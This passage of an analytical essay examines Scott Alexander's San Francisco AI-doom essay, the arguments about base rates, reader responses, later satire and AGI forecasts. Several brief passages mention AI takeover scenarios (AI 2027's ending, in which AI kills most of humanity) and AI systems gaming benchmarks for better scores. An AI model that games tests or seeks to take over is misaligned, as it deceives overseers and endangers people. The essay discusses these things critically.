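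The argument is weakest where it infers future progress from past progress. The 30% holds only if the next lifetime contains about as much progress as the last one, and deBoer had argued that progress slowed sharply after about 1970. He thought plumbing, electricity and germ theory mattered far more than the iPhone. Alexander answered with productivity figures that already reflect the past slowdown, but they can't rule out a further one.

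His 30% also supports the narrator less than it might seem to. Spread evenly over the four decades or so of deBoer's life, it comes to about 4% for the six years between the essay and 2029, and over an eighty-year life, about 2%. These are the chances of a new industrial revolution, which most people might survive and enjoy.

Alexander had no comparable estimate for the end of the world. He pointed out that if it happened tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have been right to expect it in their lifetimes, so it wouldn't be an absurd coincidence. He recognised that this bears only on how surprised we should be if the end comes, and doesn't show how likely that is. To estimate that likelihood, he would have needed something like the doomsday argument, associated with the physicist Brandon Carter. It assumes that you are a random member of the human race. You would then be unlikely to be among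 the very first humans, so the total number who will ever live probably isn't vastly larger than the number so far.

Readers argued about that starting point in a comment thread at Astral Codex Ten. One defended it by saying that a person born at 11:30 in the morning who doubles 11.5 hours will guess that a day lasts 23 hours, which is close. A person born on the seventh of the month will guess that a month lasts 14 days, which is the right order of magnitude. An opponent replied that doubling the nine letters in "inflation" gives 18 days, a better estimate of a month from a plainly worthless method. The opponent's main objection was that our birth dates aren't drawn from the whole of human history. We were born when our parents had us, and we couldn't have been born in the distant future instead. That objection seems right. If so, the 7% still answers the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't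 work as a forecast.

### Evidence and the narrator's walk

Alexander didn't want his priors to count for much anyway. He wrote that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but that a person who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number at once. A reader made the same point under deBoer's post, comparing nuclear weapons to a plane's missing wing. Plane crashes are extremely rare, but that is no comfort to a passenger who has just watched a wing come off.

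DeBoer allowed for exceptions if there was extraordinary evidence. But his rule would have failed during a period he himself considered immensely consequential, from about 1830 to 1970. Those years make up less than 0.05% of his 300,000 years, so anybody who applied the rule in 1900 would have concluded that nothing special was going on.

His point about psychology is stronger. People do overrate their own era, and those who sell its technology have reasons to encourage them. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he recalled that when he was at school in 1998, he heard a distinguished geneticist predict that sequencing the human genome would make doctors obsolete within a decade.

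Assuming that we live at a typical time can also favour the people deBoer is criticising. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend nobody understands should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely. If it says 100,000 years, an eruption within the hour is extremely unlikely. Alexander dates the rapid improvement of AI from 2019, so the rule gives it another seven years on average, with a 22% chance of ending within two. In March 2023 the trend was four years old, and the same formula would have given it a 40% chance of lasting until 2029. That is much higher than deBoer's number, though it rests on a similar assumption. But it is only an estimate of whether AI keeps improving,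 not of whether the result kills anyone.

The LessWrong user Shmi wrote *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, whose subtitle sets Alexander against Copernicus. It doesn't record any change in Alexander's position. It applies the Copernican idea to space. Shmi argues that if AI could destroy its makers and go on expanding, this should have happened elsewhere, and we should see the effects in the sky. A commenter objected that we don't see any civilisations that survived AI either, so we can't tell from the empty sky which outcome is more common.

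In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander that the economy would remain basically normal for three years. According to a comment at Astral Codex Ten, the stake was $5,000 and the settlement date was 14 February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying he chose measures such as unemployment and wages because nobody can redefine them afterwards, as they can "AGI". According to TBPN Digest, Alexander asked for ten years instead, and deBoer took this as a retreat. It needn't be one, since Alexander has published forecasts that most jobs will be automated in the late 2030s. A normal economy in February 2029 would therefore count against the narrator more than against Alexander.

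The narrator has no evidence as clear as a Hollywood sign. On his walk he sees a man mumbling, two strangers' clothes and a billboard upside down in a creek, and he reads the end of the world into each of them, as he could have done in almost any year. Observations that are just as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one shouldn't change anyone's estimate, and finding doom in the letters "SF" is a good example of the faulty reasoning that MacAskill told us to suspect. The news that month did contain real evidence, such as GPT-4's jump from around the bottom tenth to around the top tenth on the simulated bar exam, but the narrator mentions GPT-4 only as a monthly bill. If he had considered the exam result, he would have been justified in taking seriously the possibility of a transformation within his lifetime, but not in expecting the world to end in six years.

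## How have readers and later events treated it?

Searches turn up no sustained published response to Scott Alexander's *Half an Hour Before Dawn in San Francisco*, whether on LessWrong, Hacker News or r/slatestarcodex (a Reddit forum for his readers), or in a later essay. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a large readership, but it is unclear what those readers thought of this piece.

The closest thing to a verdict is a list of the century's best blog posts, which leaves the essay out. At Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley where rationalists often meet, somebody wrote the years of this century on a whiteboard and invited visitors to fill in the best blog post of each. *A Blogger's Guide to the 21st Century*, a LessWrong post, records the results, which include five of Alexander's other posts, among them "Meditations on Moloch". For 2023, the organiser chose another writer's account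 of spending five thousand hours in charities, and the visitors chose nothing. The omission is weak evidence, since the board had room for only two posts a year and leaves out almost everything written on the internet. One of the five, "The Pyramid and the Garden" (2016), explains why anyone who checks enough patterns will eventually find an astonishing coincidence, a point that also applies to the narrator's use of the number 86 in the San Francisco essay.

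Alexander's satires about Bay Area house parties have drawn more visible responses than this essay. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten thanked "every applicable entity" for them, while admitting to understanding perhaps half of the references. The blogger davekasten imitated them in *Every Bay Area “Walled Compound”*, which offers "apologies and thanks" to Alexander and three other writers before sending "you", the reader, to Berkeley in search of a last-minute bed at Lighthaven. The satires are probably easier to imitate than the essay, which relies on a poem about a doomed city and an outing before dawn. In the satires, you go to a party and strangers describe their terrible companies, so anyone who has been to such a party can supply new companies.

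### Alexander returns to San Francisco

On 30 March 2023, five days after its reading of the essay, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released Alexander's "Turing Test", a story about a game show in 2028, a year before the deadline given by the essay's narrator. A linguist from Berkeley faces five hidden contestants, and the show promises to separate "man from machine".

In April 2025 Alexander and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far more capable than any human. It has two endings, and in the worse one AI kills most of humanity in 2030.

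Alexander returned to the subject of San Francisco in August 2026 with *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, the tenth satire in the series. It starts from the essayist Paul Graham's idea that every city sends its residents a message. New York's is that you should make more money, and Berkeley's is that you should live better. San Francisco's message comes in two voices. The first, which has a faint Sumerian accent, urges people to "pierce the veil" between their world and the infinite. It doesn't promise they will like what they find, and appeals only to the curiosity that ruined Faust and Pandora. The second repeatedly shouts "STONKS!", internet slang for shares. Alexander adds that, according to legend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hears both voices all the time.

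The first voice returns to the summoning circle of the 2023 essay, but Alexander now gives curiosity and greed as people's motives for standing in it. These explanations are much more ordinary, and more convincing, than what the earlier essay offers. It barely explains why anyone in San Francisco would want to call up something they can't put down. The narrator says the city is impatient and blames the coffee. Money appears only as something residents spend, on rent and on GPT-4, and nobody seems to be getting rich.

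In the satire, San Franciscans share Alexander's habit of using company to keep off morbid thoughts. When the "demonic babble" becomes too much, they hold house parties to drown it out with alcohol, loud music and tedious conversation. The series had been running for years when Alexander gave its parties the same origin as his own dread.

Most of the party is much sillier than anything in the essay. A guest called Tran has taught himself to talk like a chatbot. He reasons that AI companies ask people to rate their models' answers, so the surviving style must be the one people like best. He now has dates almost every night. People at the party admire him for sounding like software, whereas the essay's narrator had imagined people admiring his daughter for her "normal organic body". Another guest, in a "NEWSOM/CLAUDE 2028" T-shirt, studies AI consciousness for a pornography site, whose customers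 will ask a machine for anything as long as they are sure it can't judge them.

A sign on the front door says that there are no benchmark answer keys in the building, and guests have to leave their phones in a metal-lined box outside. Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare AI models, and an answer key would let a bad model get full marks. Near the end, the guest whom the story calls "you" asks a friend to stop a man with a repulsive recruitment company. The friend picks up a phone and says into it that the man has an answer key. The lights go out, and the two friends run from the sound of something devouring the party. Alexander never shows the attackers, but they are presumably AI systems that will do anything for a better score. The joke is about a real problem, since developers have often seen models find ways to score well without doing the task.

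The narrator of "Half An Hour Before Dawn In San Francisco" is complicit only as a customer, and he nods at the madman and lets him pass. In Alexander's later piece, "you" say that you will do anything to get rid of one man, which turns out to mean having a house full of people killed, some of them your friends. But the world survives the evening, and a person can apparently stay safe by keeping phones out of the house. The earlier essay is more frightening because its narrator knows nothing about what is coming. By August 2026 Alexander could make fun of real systems with recognisable bad habits, such as overusing dashes, and noticing those habits makes it hard to dread the systems in quite the same way.

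### Other visitors

In *Notes from San Francisco*, Schneider (2025) writes that he felt the same impatience in the city and loved it. He had spent two weeks around the Bay Area that September for his newsletter, ChinaTalk. On the East Coast, he writes, anyone who describes a new project will first get five questions about how it will fail. His wife left the Bay Area convinced that she could found a company, and spent the next month working on it. Under the words "Dreamers encouraged", he quotes Joan Didion's description of California as "the last stop" for people who came from somewhere else, which is close to Alexander's picture of people leaving Pakistan, Nigeria and Michigan for one city. The quotation comes from a less encouraging essay, about a woman in Southern California who was convicted of murdering her husband. Didion thought that people who don't remember the past were in danger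 of believing anything.

The playwright Matthew Gasda was more hostile in an April 2025 UnHerd article, where he asked how a "technologically optimised overclass" would see everybody else. Alexander's narrator doesn't divide the city like this. His "we" includes the commuters, the strangers in traditional dress and the man who mumbles, and he expects the same thing to happen to all of them. This is generous, but the essay leaves out the inequality that Gasda noticed. The people on the pavement aren't equally responsible for AI, and they won't share equally in the profits if it goes well.

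Sam Kriss's "Child's Play", in the March 2026 issue of *Harper's*, begins with San Francisco's advertisements. Kriss, a British essayist, found that most of them offered obscure business software to people who were assumed to be running a startup, while ads in other cities would offer food or a car. He also met young founders, including Roy Lee of Cluely, a company that became notorious for selling software to help people cheat in job interviews. Alexander's narrator fears a machine that comes to life, but Kriss worries more about people who would like to stop thinking, some of whom he could observe directly.

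### The signs, the rent and the cars

The essay's narrator takes in only two letters of a billboard and imagines the doom himself. Advertisers have since made the menace explicit. In December 2024 Artisan, a startup selling AI sales agents, put up billboards in San Francisco with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, told the news site SFGATE that the advertisements were "somewhat dystopian, but so is AI". They were also a stunt, since Artisan itself kept hiring humans.

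In 2025 another billboard advertised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of AI more capable than humans. In the essay, two years earlier, the narrator reached a warning about ignoring Eliezer only through a reflection, a misread number and a badly garbled story from Genesis. The two advertisements show that by 2025 a person could pick up the narrator's fear from billboards, without having read any blogs. They don't show that the essay was right about AI, because companies will put up almost anything that gets attention, and publishers need to sell books.

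San Francisco rent has not become a bargain. According to Arena Magazine, by 2024 a $10,000-a-month Airbnb had replaced the legendary startup garage. The magazine describes a typical group house as four bachelors in three bedrooms, with a broken stove, curtains that don't work and often ants. If four people split that rent, each pays $30,000 a year. This is the price of a furnished short-term rental for people in a hurry, so it doesn't show what most San Franciscans pay. But the narrator had these renters in mind when he wrote about front-row seats, and they kept coming. Some of them have made a lot of money from AI companies, so for them the rent was a good investment, though in a more ordinary, financial sense than he meant.

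The self-driving cars with lidars "like silly hats" have changed more than anything else he saw. In March 2023 they were a local curiosity, and Waymo and Cruise were competing to run them. Cruise lost its California permits that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Waymo expanded to other cities, including Los Angeles and Austin, and has found in its own studies that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers do.

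In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets. So far, the one kind of AI that the narrator could see on his walk has behaved like an ordinary technology. It has probably prevented many injuries, it sometimes makes stupid mistakes, and a regulator can order it off the road. This is only modest comfort about the systems he feared, because a car's mistakes happen in one place, where the police can see them, and the car isn't trying to become more capable.

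### Three years into the countdown

The narrator thought San Francisco would be unwilling to wait six years for the world to end. By December 2026, more than three and a half years had passed. If he meant that the world would end within that time, he was wrong, but Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 now looks less eccentric than it did.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was already giving a similar date in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel there was about an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028. By AGI he means an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do.

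AI Impacts, a research group, got a much later date when it surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked them when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. AI Impacts told the researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the estimate leaves out the chance that a war or a ban on research slows progress.

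The two decades between Legg's date and the researchers' date overstate their disagreement, because the two forecasts are about different things. Legg's AGI could match a typical person at most mental tasks and still be worse than a very good tax lawyer, while the survey asked about every task, including physical ones such as plumbing. Both forecasts also date from 2023, and AI has since improved so quickly that many of the researchers would probably give earlier dates now. Someone who accepted both forecasts would still think AGI quite likely by 2028, but would expect people to remain better than machines at some things for perhaps two decades after that. That period would be strange to live through, but it isn't what the narrator means by the end of time.

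Neither date is a forecast of human extinction. Even if AGI arrives by 2028, AI could be doing most office work in 2029 with people still living in San Francisco. The narrator's deadline assumes both that AGI will arrive by then and that it will kill us, and the forecasts have added support only for the first assumption.

### People who could stop

The essay's charge of complicity was always weak against a customer with a $20 subscription. It is stronger against the people who build the systems, but the only one who appears in the essay is Kurzweil, walking into his office.

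*The Company Man*, a short story posted on LessWrong, is narrated by a man who improves reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, for a short-video app. He calls the addicts he passes "fentanyl zombies" because the phrase helps him feel detached, and he describes this habit as prompting himself, as one would prompt a chatbot. His colleagues are very nice and clever, but he thinks they are much worse than he is because they don't seem to need any such trick to live with the job. He feels both "trapped by and complicit in" systems far larger than himself, which is roughly the position of the unknown speaker whom Alexander quotes about continuing in wicked deeds. But the company man keeps going to work even though he is detached enough from it to know that he feels guilty, whereas Alexander's speaker would have to deny who he is in order to stop.

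*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter of March 2023, offered a more practical answer to the problem than guilt. It called for every lab to pause together, and for governments to impose the pause if the labs didn't quickly agree to one. An engineer who resigns will probably be replaced, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so each can truthfully say that stopping would achieve little. A way to slow everyone down together would remove that excuse.

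The signatories of the pause letter think people can still choose how fast AI develops, so they disagree with the essay's quoted speaker, who thinks the city has no choice but to carry on. They were too hopeful about the labs and governments, since no pause followed. Signing didn't oblige anyone to stop, and Elon Musk, who signed, launched his own AI company that July. Nobody in the essay asks for a pause. The narrator and his neighbours have paid to watch, and it doesn't occur to any of them that some of the people watching work on AI.
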